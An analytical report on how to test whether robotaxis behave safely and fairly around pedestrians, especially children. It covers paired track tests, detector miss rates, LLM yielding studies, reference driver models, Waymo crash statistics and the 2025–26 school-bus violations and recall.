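This is a reason to use examiners as well as measurements. An authority could show 20 trained examiners recordings of the same scene without telling them whether a person or a machine was driving. If 19 of them fail the vehicle that edges forward, "considerate" is testable in that case, even without a complete definition. If they split 11 to 9 over a vehicle that waits but leaves its headlights on full beam, the word does not determine whether the vehicle should pass, and a manufacturer could fairly complain about failing.

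Examiners are likely to disagree most when consideration for one person burdens another. Suppose a child is standing at a crossing outside the school, looking at her phone, and a bus carrying forty people is behind the robotaxi. Waiting five seconds for her is considerate. After a minute, the bus passengers deserve consideration too, and the draft principles do not specify how long the vehicle should wait.

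## Controlled tests of perception and driving behaviour

A tester can find out whether children make a robotaxi slow down outside a school by comparing runs with and without children present. The same approach works for other features of a scene.

### Changing one feature at a time

Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing. *MarMot* (2023), a paper on monitoring driving systems while they run, explains that the tester alters a source test case in a specified way to make a follow-up case, then compares the two outputs. For example, brightening a photograph slightly should leave an image classifier's answer almost unchanged. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either case. The method suits driving because people who disagree about the right speed for passing a school may still agree that it should be lower when a child is at the kerb.

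A test can require a vehicle's behaviour to change when the scene changes, or require it to stay the same. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) lists examples of both. The vehicle should slow down when a pedestrian appears at the roadside, when it rains or when night falls, but its steering around an obstacle should not depend on the obstacle's size. If the obstacle is a pedestrian, a vehicle that gives a child more room than an adult would fail that test. The tester therefore has to decide which features should matter before running the tests.

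*AutoMT* (2025) uses a language model to turn traffic rules into tests. For example, a rule about red lights becomes a test in which the software adds a red light as the vehicle approaches an intersection, and the vehicle should slow down. This method can produce many tests quickly, but only for features that a traffic rule mentions.

A vehicle can also pass such a test and still drive badly. If it drives past an empty pavement at 50 km/h and past a child at 48, it passes because it slowed down for the child. *MarMot* warns that satisfying the expected relation does not guarantee correct behaviour, so the tester also needs to set a maximum speed beside the child.

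### An adult, a child and a change of coat

Suppose a tester sets up a street with a 30 km/h limit on a test track. A robotaxi drives past an adult dummy in a clean coat, standing at the kerb and facing the road. The tester then replaces the adult with a child dummy in the same place and pose, wearing a coat of the same colour, and repeats the run with the same starting speed, light and traffic. As a control, the tester also repeats the run with the adult dummy in a worn coat that is as easy to see as the clean one.

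The tester measures three outputs. Approach speed is the vehicle's speed when its front bumper draws level with the dummy. Lateral gap is the smallest distance between the dummy and the side of the vehicle. Braking onset is the distance from the dummy at which the vehicle starts to slow down. The averages below are invented.

| Scene | Approach speed | Lateral gap | Braking onset |
|---|---|---|---|
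| Adult, clean coat | 26 km/h | 1.3 m | 16 m before |
| Child, clean coat | 18 km/h | 1.7 m | 30 m before |
| Adult, worn coat | 26 km/h | 1.3 m | 16 m before |

This vehicle responds to the child but not to the coat. Approach speed alone would be a poor summary, because a vehicle that braked hard at the last moment could also reach 18 km/h, although it had probably detected the child late.

The coat is a useful control because human drivers respond to clothing. UT Austin's *Unyielding Bias* reports that drivers yielded less often to pedestrians who had darker skin or showed signs of homelessness, such as worn clothes, even after the researchers allowed for pedestrians who broke the crossing rules. A driving system trained on recordings of human drivers could learn the same habit. A high-visibility jacket would be a worse control because it is easier to see and may mean its wearer is working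 in the road.

Results vary even between runs with the same setup, so the tester has to decide beforehand how small a difference can be ignored. Suppose speeds in such runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 km/h, and a difference of less than 1 km/h doesn't matter. With five runs for each coat, the measured difference is uncertain by about 2.5 km/h in either direction, so finding "no significant difference" would show very little. With 50 runs for each coat, the uncertainty falls to about 0.8 km/h, and a measured difference close to zero would be good evidence that the coat has no effect large enough to matter.

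A vehicle that passes the adult and the child at the same speed may still be safe, because it may pass every pedestrian slowly enough for a child. If the vehicle slows down for the child, a further run with a short adult would show whether it is responding only to height.

### Language models that decide whether to yield

Some researchers want language models to supply common sense to driving systems. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, tested four such models with scenes that differed only in who the pedestrian was. They began with street images in which a pedestrian was close to the car and about to cross. A model described each image, and the researchers removed any mention of the person's gender, which left 3,157 descriptions. They then added a personal characteristic, such as age, religion or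 disability, and recorded whether each tested model chose to stop.

Llama-3.1, Mistral and GPT-4o stopped almost every time for most groups of pedestrians. Qwen-3 had a median stop rate of about 70 per cent. It stopped in 92 per cent of scenes when the description gave no gender, but in 61 per cent when the pedestrian was female. It stopped for 10 per cent of pedestrians described as paralysed, and all four models stopped less often for this group.

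Every pedestrian was about to cross, so it is hard to think of a good reason to stop less often for women. The result for paralysed pedestrians is less clear, because the description of a paralysed person stepping off the kerb is odd, and the model may have predicted that this person would not move.

Photographs are harder to alter than text, so Yoldas and colleagues used a different test for models that take images. Each model first judged whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car had to stop to let them cross safely. For images where the answer was yes, the researchers asked the model separately whether the car should stop and which groups the pedestrian seemed to belong to. This shows whether the model yields less to people it classifies as members of a group, even if the classification is wrong.

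The models' answers were often inconsistent. In scenes where LLaVA-NeXT had already answered that the car had to stop, its median stop rate was only 1 per cent. The highest median was 30 per cent, for Qwen-3-VL. For developers, this inconsistency is a more serious problem than the differences between groups, because it makes a model unfit to make the stopping decision for any group.

These experiments tested models without a vehicle. Most of the models were small, and all gave one-word answers about a single moment. A car might have separate emergency braking that stops it regardless of the language model's output. The results therefore do not show how any robotaxi now on the road treats pedestrians, but they are a good reason for developers to run the same pairs on a complete system.

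### Which pedestrians detectors miss

A vehicle can treat people unequally before it makes any decision, if its software detects some of them less reliably. A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds in an image. In the usual test, it has missed a person if none of its boxes overlaps the correct one by at least half. The miss rate for a group is

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{people missed}}{\text{people found} + \text{people missed}}$$

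The best-known comparison, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four collections of street scenes. Annotators had labelled 20,115 people as adults or children, and 3,513 by skin tone. The paper's first version reported that the detectors' miss rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7.52 points higher for dark-skinned than for light-skinned people. King's College London publicised both results in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*.

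In the revised version, there was still an age gap, of 20.14 percentage points, but no significant skin-tone gap. The average miss rates were 30.15 per cent for light-skinned people and 29.71 per cent for dark-skinned people. These results replace the earlier finding of a 7.5-point skin-tone gap. The table shows the revised results for age.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points |
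|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |

CSP has the smallest gap in detection between adults and children, so by this measure it is the fairest detector. But it misses half of the children, while Faster R-CNN misses about a quarter. Parents would be right to prefer Faster R-CNN, even though its gap is larger. Reporting only the gap can therefore make a detector that misses more children look better.

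Children had a significantly higher miss rate than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Only 591 of the labelled people were children, but the gap remained when Li and colleagues reduced the number of adults to as little as a fifth of the original. At night, the average miss rates rose to 63 per cent for children and 38 per cent for adults. The night figure for children is less certain, because the main night-time dataset contained only 68 of them. The detectors also missed women more often than men at night, by 3.4 percentage points, but there was almost no difference by day.

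Children's smaller size probably explains part of the age gap. A person's height in an image is inversely proportional to their distance from the camera, so a 1.2-metre child at 34 metres looks as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at 50 metres. A detector that needs a minimum number of pixels would find the child later than the adult, but would still find her. At 30 km/h, the robotaxi can stop in about 9 metres, so the delay might not matter.

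*Descriptor* (2026), which presents a dataset for pedestrian detection, notes that American rules require a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h to detect pedestrians at least 50 metres away. It calculates that a child one metre tall at that distance would be only 16.5 pixels high on one sensor and 23.3 on another. Li and colleagues labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels high and mostly or fully visible, so their results do not cover distant or half-hidden children.

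### Posture and partly hidden bodies

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The test used eight detectors, some of them among the earlier eight, and compared results across postures, viewing angles and hidden parts of the body. The paper did not retest the age or skin-tone results, although it cites an earlier study in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults.

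At a moderate confidence threshold, the detectors' average miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together, who are usually standing still, than for people with their legs apart or bent. The rate for people seen from the side was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the car and 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind. People crossing the road usually appear from the side, so detectors do worse on some of the pedestrians they most need to detect.

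Hiding part of the body had a larger effect. The miss rate rose by an average of 21.1 points when something hid a joint in the lower body, such as a knee, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head, and the legs are the first part that a parked car hides. The differences went in the same direction when Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked only at people more than 110 pixels high, so they are not explained by some people appearing small in the images.

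A child standing side-on behind a car bonnet combines several of these difficulties. The study measured each difficulty separately, so the figures cannot simply be added up, but testers can use them to decide which scenes to try first.

### From single images to a moving vehicle

The miss rate of 44 per cent is for single photographs, whereas a robotaxi's cameras take many images each second. If misses were independent, a detector with that rate would miss the same child in ten images in a row only about once in 3,700 times. However, they are not independent, because whatever hides a child in one image usually still hides her in the next. The true miss rate over ten images therefore lies somewhere between 1 in 3,700 and 44 per cent, and a test on single photographs cannot measure it.

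A robotaxi may also have lidar and radar, and its software combines their signals with the camera images. But even when the software detects a child, it may predict her movements poorly. *Pedestrian intersection safety project RSEAT final report 2025* (2025) notes that most public datasets for predicting pedestrians' movements mainly represent majority populations, which could make predictions less reliable for children, older adults and disabled people.

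Car manufacturers do not publish details of their detectors. According to The Next Web (2023), Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, is confident that these detectors have the same problems because manufacturers typically build on the same open-source systems. This is weak evidence about a robotaxi fleet that trains its own software on its own recordings, though it may have been a fair guess about many cars in 2023. A company could test for these problems directly, without revealing how its software works, by moving the adult and child dummies past the complete vehicle at different distances and partly behind a parked car.

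### Reference drivers

Paired tests show whether a vehicle responds to a feature, but not whether it responds well enough. One way to set a standard is to calculate what a good human driver would have done. UN Regulation No. 157 uses this method for automated lane keeping systems, which drive on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited. Its driver models cover three events: another vehicle cutting in, the vehicle ahead leaving the lane to reveal a slower one, and the vehicle ahead braking.

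One of the regulation's two models uses the speeds of both vehicles, the distance between them and the other vehicle's sideways movement to simulate a driver's response to a cut-in. The modelled driver notices the other vehicle once it has moved 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, spends 0.4 seconds judging the risk, and starts braking 0.75 seconds after that. Braking then takes 0.6 seconds to build up to a maximum of about 7.6 m/s².

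Suppose the automated vehicle is travelling at 80 km/h, and a car doing 60 km/h cuts in. The modelled driver needs a gap of about 10 metres when he notices the car to avoid hitting it. If the gap is 12 metres, he avoids the crash, so the automated vehicle must avoid it too. If the gap is 8 metres, he crashes, and the regulation does not require the automated vehicle to do better. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes this as separating preventable from unpreventable scenarios.

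It is doubtful whether the two models represent good drivers. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* applied both to 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle had cut in. One model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three cases where the humans had not. The other tended to brake well before the humans. A manufacturer could therefore pass or fail in the same scenario depending on which model is used.

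Waymo, which operates robotaxis, compares its system with a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The modelled driver is sober and always watching the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that its response time depends on how quickly a situation turns from normal into an obvious conflict, which Waymo calls the ramp-up time:

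$$t_{\text{response}} = \alpha + \beta\, t_{\text{ramp-up}}$$

The model responds faster to a car that swerves across its path than to one that drifts over, because a gradual change takes longer to recognise as dangerous. Waymo fitted the model to human drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began. A lower value of $\alpha$ makes the modelled driver react faster and the test stricter, and Waymo chooses that value itself.

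The tests make the automated vehicle respond to a conflict that someone else started. They compare how often it and the modelled driver have collisions, and how often those collisions would injure someone. The results show whether the system avoids harm at least as well as an attentive human would *once the conflict has begun*.

### When the test starts too late

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car, six metres in front of a robotaxi travelling at 30 km/h. The robotaxi starts braking after 0.3 seconds, while the human reference driver needs one second. Both then brake at 7 m/s². The driver in the third row of the table also needs one second to react, but slowed down before reaching the parked car.

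| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 30 km/h | 0.3 s | Hits the child at 16 km/h |
| Reference driver | 30 km/h | 1.0 s | Hits the child at 30 km/h |
| Driver who slowed earlier | 15 km/h | 1.0 s | Stops 0.6 m short |

A robotaxi can easily outperform the reference driver and still hit a child whom an ordinary person driving more carefully would not have touched. The comparison doesn't show this because the reference driver takes over when the child appears, at the robotaxi's speed. The faster the robotaxi approaches, the worse the reference driver does. Waymo compared its vehicle with an attentive human driver after one of its vehicles hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

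The comparison can still be useful because it shows whether the vehicle's sensors, software and brakes respond faster than a person, which can save lives. But outperforming the reference driver does not prove that the vehicle drove carefully. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* says that Waymo combines several methods to evaluate its system, so a developer could check approach speeds separately.

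Track tests with a fixed speed do not show whether a car would slow down by itself before a hazard appears. In one test by Euro NCAP, which gives safety ratings to new cars, a child dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles. The tester chooses the car's speed, so the result shows only how well the car brakes.

Regulation No. 157 contains one precaution that applies before anything goes wrong. According to the copy on Lexploria, an automated vehicle travelling at 50 km/h must stay at least 20.8 metres behind the vehicle in front, whether or not that vehicle is about to brake. A similar rule could set a maximum speed for passing parked cars.

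Another solution is to start the reference driver earlier. The tester could begin both drives 100 metres before the parked car and let each driver choose a speed without knowing whether a child will appear. Most runs should have nobody stepping out, because otherwise the developer could tune the vehicle to expect a child every time. Somebody would still have to decide how slowly the reference driver passes an empty-looking pavement, and could reasonably base that on recordings of good drivers on similar streets.

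### Common sense and driving examiners

De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, argue that a driving test for machines has to cover more than one for people. Society presumes, rightly or wrongly, that people who pass a short driving test have enough common sense to cope with situations it didn't include. There is not yet good reason to presume the same of an automated vehicle.

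One proposal is to keep the aim of trolley-style dilemmas, which is to learn about a driver from its choices, but to use realistic situations. Tests of the rules of the road would then include tests of common sense. On a school street, for example, a double-parked car might block the lane while its driver loads shopping into the boot. A sensible robotaxi would wait a little, then cross the solid line slowly once the other lane was clear. If the driver had just closed the boot and was getting back in, it would be better to keep waiting. The traffic rules are the same in both scenes, so a vehicle that followed only the painted line would behave the same way in both.

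The answers are hard to mark. In the scene with the driver closing the boot, most people would probably accept either a short wait or a careful pass, and a test that accepted only one would measure agreement with the person who wrote it. It would be better to use scenes where sensible drivers agree, or to fail only behaviour that almost nobody would defend.

Driving examiners already judge how people drive before a hazard appears. A British examiner can mark a learner down for passing parked cars too fast even if nobody steps out. A comparison with a reference driver would miss this fault if it began only when a hazard appeared. *Automated vehicles* explains that officials will first use the behavioural competencies adapted from the examiners' framework when considering applications for commercial pilots. The government expects the competencies to support full authorisation later.

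Under the Dutch method, assessors compare the automated system with a driver who could start training as an examiner, using several categories that draw on existing standards for human driving. This benchmark is fairly concrete, because such drivers exist and a researcher could record them on the same road. But the method is meant for automated lane keeping, so the Dutch authority has not yet had to specify how such a driver should drive past a school.

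Examiners can judge only what happens during an assessment drive. If a vehicle goes too fast past one parked car in 50, an examiner who watches it pass ten has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no mistake. A person who handles ten parked cars well will probably handle the eleventh the same way, but software may fail because of a shadow or a pedestrian's unusual coat. Simulation can repeat the scene thousands of times, although a simulated child may not look enough like a real one to expose the fault. It therefore makes sense to use both assessment drives and simulation.

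### Carrying the results into a safety case

Three published standards help developers to organise such evidence. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. For example, a detector may miss a child behind a car bonnet while working as designed. Developers who follow the standard look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the known hazards and search for unknown ones. A developer who reads that detectors struggle when something hides a person's legs would add low obstacles to the list of triggering conditions, then either improve the detector or lower the vehicle's speed, and test again.

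ISO 34502, also from 2022, gives a method for building test scenarios and using them to evaluate safety. It considers problems with perception, surrounding traffic and vehicle control. Reference driver models suit this method because they help to decide which foreseeable crashes a good driver would have prevented. The standard covers only limited-access highways, so a robotaxi developer can use the method for a school street but has to work out which scenarios that street needs.

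UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. Its long lists of topics that the developer must consider make it harder to overlook a hazard, and it requires an independent assessment. However, the standard prescribes no particular tests or pass marks, and it does not cover acceptable levels of risk or the ethics of the product's behaviour.

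A safety case for the school street could include miss rates for children, the results with the adult and child dummies, and examiners' reports from real streets at the end of the school day. An assessor could then ask why the detector tests left out children behind parked cars. But the standards do not specify whether the speed limit beside a child should be 18 or 12 km/h, so the developer has to choose a figure and defend it.

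The developer also chooses which pairs to run. One pair could compare an elderly man standing on the pavement with the same man lying on it, well away from the vehicle's path. For this pair, the tester would have to add an output to the list, such as whether the vehicle alerted remote assistance.

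## Crash statistics and school-zone incidents in a deployed fleet

A track test covers only the scenes its designer thought of. On public roads, Waymo's robotaxis also encounter scenes that no test designer planned, and by the end of June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles there without a human driver. Their crash record is good evidence of how often they hurt people compared with human drivers, but weaker evidence of how they behave around children near schools, because driving in those situations is a tiny part of the total.

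### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles up to the end of January 2025. "Rider-only" means that nobody sat behind the wheel. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the American road safety agency, NHTSA, and its mileage from a public website that Waymo maintains. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes and state figures for miles driven. The basic calculation is

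$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{Waymo vehicles in crashes} \,/\, \text{Waymo miles}}{\text{human-driven vehicles in crashes} \,/\, \text{human miles}}$$

The formula counts each vehicle in a crash because a collision between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles. Counting that collision once would make the human rate look too low. Vehicles are counted regardless of fault, so a robotaxi is included even if another car runs into it at a red light.

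The researchers sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest total reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96 per cent below the human rate (95% confidence interval 87 to 99). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell significantly. No type showed a statistically significant increase, although the mileage could be too low to detect an increase in a rare type.

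The table compares figures that the British consultation paper *Automated vehicles* quotes for these 56.7 million miles with newer figures from Waymo. The newer figures cover Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and come from a company announcement on 24 September 2026, not a journal article.

| Reduction compared with human drivers | To January 2025 (56.7m miles) | To June 2026 (270m miles) |
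|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian injury crashes | 92% | 93% |
| Cyclist injury crashes | 82% | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injury crashes | 82% | 82% |
| Crashes with serious injury or worse | 85% | 95% |

The reductions held up while the mileage grew almost fivefold, so a lucky start is an unlikely explanation.

Waymo also reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. That works out to about 185 crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers. The company's claim that at least 841 people avoided injury assumes one injured person per crash. It also depends on the estimated human crash rate, which affects the count more than the percentage. If the true rate were a fifth lower, Waymo would have avoided about 636 crashes, but the reduction would still be 77 per cent.

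### Which human drivers

The study matched its benchmark to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and operating areas, but did not exclude drunk, tired or distracted drivers. A fleet that beats this benchmark is safer than the average driver on the same kinds of streets, but may still be less safe than a careful and competent one. Under the tenth of Britain's draft principles, comparisons should use human drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey the traffic rules. That is a fairer standard for a machine that cannot get drunk, but it is hard to apply because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

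Another option is to compare robotaxis with people who do the same job. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, who also stop often at busy kerbs. Its rates ranged from about 14 to 64 crashes per million miles across the groups of human and automated vehicles. These rates are not comparable with Waymo's recent rate of about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, because they also count crashes without injuries. Waymo had also reported only about a million miles of driverless pilot operation for that comparison, so its early results are a poor guide to the fleet's current performance.

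The measured reduction in crashes also depends on which crashes are counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that, over Waymo's first 7.1 million rider-only miles, Kusano and colleagues found an 80 per cent lower rate of injury crashes but only a 55 per cent lower rate of police-reported crashes. A company would give a rosier picture by advertising only the injury figure than by advertising only the police-reported one.

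### What an average can hide

A fleet can have a lower crash rate than human drivers overall and still be more dangerous than they are in some cities. Suppose human drivers have 0.1 serious-injury crashes per million miles in one city and 0.4 in another, while a fleet that drives the same distance in each has a rate of 0.2 in both. The fleet's rate is 20 per cent lower than the average human rate of 0.25, but it is twice the human rate in the first city.

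A fleet can injure fewer people per mile than human drivers overall and still injure more at certain times of day. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet drives 1 per cent of its miles near schools when children are arriving or leaving, and injures people on those miles at twice the human rate. If its rate on all other miles is 82 per cent below the human rate, and human drivers are equally dangerous in both settings, its overall injury rate is still about 80 per cent below theirs.

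This is possible, but Waymo's figures do not show that it has happened. The breakdown by crash type already makes some hidden harms less likely, since the table would have shown it if the fleet protected its passengers at the expense of cyclists. A breakdown by time and by distance from the nearest school would also help, although each category would contain few crashes.

### Checks by outsiders

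Outside analysts have mostly accepted that Waymo's vehicles are safer than human drivers. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support this claim. The consultation paper *Automated vehicles* cites research, based on data supplied by Waymo, that found 88 per cent fewer property damage insurance claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. It cautions that these results concern one operator and that other companies' vehicles may do worse.

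*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving, without needing mileage data from any company. If one type falls by a larger percentage than crashes overall, its share shrinks. For instance, if intersection crashes started at 30 per cent of the total and fell by 96 per cent while all crashes fell by 80 per cent, their share would drop to 6 per cent. According to the paper, its results are consistent with Waymo's reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The method cannot show that a fleet is safe, however, because a fleet with five times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

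Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) raise two other limits. Waymo's vehicles drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the results don't carry over to roads such as farm tracks. Catastrophic crashes are also rare, which limits what can be concluded about them.

### Miles needed for a claim about deaths

The problem with rare events is easiest to see when there are none. Suppose a fleet's true rate is $\lambda$ deaths per mile. The probability that it drives $n$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

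$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 56.7 million miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound would be 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a rate below 1.1 per 100 million, which is close to the recent figure for all American roads, a fleet needs about 270 million miles without a death. Waymo has now driven about that far, so even a record with no deaths would barely support the claim that it is involved in fewer than 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles. City streets are also slower than motorways, so a fair benchmark for a city fleet may be lower, and showing a rate below it would take more miles.

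Injuries are much easier to measure. With about 185 injury crashes, chance alone makes the count uncertain by roughly 15 per cent in either direction, so Waymo's reduction would lie between about 79 and 85 per cent if the benchmark were exact. Waymo explained in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that conclusions about minor collisions require fewer miles because they are more frequent than severe ones, and that large differences take fewer miles to detect than small ones. At the time, its 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences only in the less severe events.

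All these calculations assume that the rate stays the same as the miles accumulate. But Waymo keeps changing its software, and a new release can introduce a fault that earlier versions did not have.

### Why Britain set no numerical target

Some people who commented on Britain's safety principles wanted a number. The government could require a fleet to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, for example, or to match the safest few per cent of them. *Automated vehicles* gives four reasons for not doing so:

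- Early deployments will be too small to show in the short to medium term whether a fleet has met the target.
- A benchmark has to be demanding without being unreachable, and safety varies between types of road.
- Collision records from some police forces have been unreliable. This hardly affects national trends but can spoil a local comparison.
- Collision statistics arrive too late. A minister who has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle cannot know how many people it will injure afterwards.

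The last reason rules out using a target to authorise a new vehicle, but it does not apply to a fleet already on the road. The first reason depends on which target the government has in mind. In a September 2025 submission also titled *Automated vehicles*, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) cites estimates that a driver in Britain has a serious or fatal collision roughly once every one to two million miles. By the rule above, 4.5 million miles without such a collision would show that a fleet has fewer than one per 1.5 million miles. A hundred robotaxis each driving 40,000 miles a year would cover that distance in just over a year. One serious collision would mean more miles were needed, and a separate target for cyclists would take far longer to test, but a modest target for the whole fleet seems feasible within a few years.

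RoSPA warns that aggregate comparisons can mask important differences. It wants regulators to count near misses and breaches of traffic law as well as collisions, because these can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. Waymo's record with school buses is a good example, because a robotaxi that drives past a bus while children are getting off doesn't appear in the crash statistics if it hits no one.

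### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side. Many also have a crossing arm at the front, which keeps children from walking where the driver can't see them. Every state requires traffic to stop for a bus showing these signals, with some exceptions for wide or divided roads.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the vehicle stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past the extended stop sign on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

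In a statement quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the vehicle's angle of approach, and that the vehicle moved slowly and kept a safe distance from the children. On this account, the vehicle failed to detect the signals. But a careful driver who could not see the lights could still have inferred that they were on, because a school bus was stopped in the road with children getting off. The vehicle also ended up on the side of the bus where the stop sign was.

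Austin had more violations. By 20 November, Waymo vehicles there were illegally passing school buses about 1.5 times a week during the school year, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). The school district asked the company to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it fixed the problem. In a letter to Waymo, the district described one vehicle that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five of the violations in the letter happened after Waymo told the district that a fix was in place.

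On 3 December, NHTSA sent Waymo a formal list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Two days later, Waymo announced a recall, which it filed on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The remedy was a software update that required no garage visit, and Waymo said it had finished installing it on 17 November.

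According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall concerned software that Waymo released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the defect could make a vehicle pass a bus after slowing or stopping. A vehicle that stops has probably registered the bus, so this looks like a failure of weighing, in which some reason to move on outranked the safety of children who might be crossing. The equivalent mistake in a rulebook would be ranking "do not stay stuck" above "stay stopped while the sign is out". But the vehicle may instead have lost track of the signals while it waited, which would be a failure of noticing.

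At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 25 million miles between the August release and the end of the update. A table of injuries would show no sign of a problem in those miles.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

The violations continued after the recall. On 19 December, a Waymo vehicle in Austin moved through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). On 12 January 2026, another vehicle passed a bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot impose rules.

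At 7:55 on a clear morning in Austin, a school bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. A Waymo vehicle was the first to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The school district had asked Waymo not to operate during those hours.

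The vehicle's software detected enough to stop and ask the right question, but the agent failed to notice the signals, or at least reported them wrongly. The software arguably also weighed the evidence badly, because it acted on a one-word answer from a person in another state while the arms were still in front of its cameras. It should require more evidence for a "No" than for a "Yes", because a wrong "No" could kill a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have delayed the passenger by perhaps a minute. For example, it could ask a second agent. If each agent were wrong once in 100 times and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. In practice they would often be looking at the same unclear image, so the gain would be smaller.

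Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said that the company's vehicles perform better around school buses than human drivers do, and Blad cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year. Peña's claim may be true, but testing it would require dividing the number of violations by the number of stopped buses encountered, for both Waymo vehicles and human drivers. Peña also said that Waymo's vehicles safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week, so even a rare fault can recur regularly. With 3,000 encounters a week, vehicles that behaved properly 99.9 per cent of the time would still commit three violations.

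Waymo has pointed out that none of these incidents caused a collision. The two districts had recorded a total of 32 violations by the end of January 2026. By the same rule for rare events, 32 passes without a collision show only that the chance of hitting someone on each pass is probably below about 9 per cent, a limit far above the risk parents would accept.

### The federal query into the recall

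The public counts changed as follows.

| Date | Austin | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 19 | – |
| 5 December 2025 | 20 | 6 |
| 29 January 2026 | 23 | 9 |

Austin's school district counts violations from the start of the 2025–26 school year, and Atlanta's counts them from May 2025. If any of Atlanta's violations happened before 20 August, the recalled software could not have caused them.

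On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, The Straits Times reported on 9 November. NHTSA said it opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the date when Waymo said the remedy was complete.

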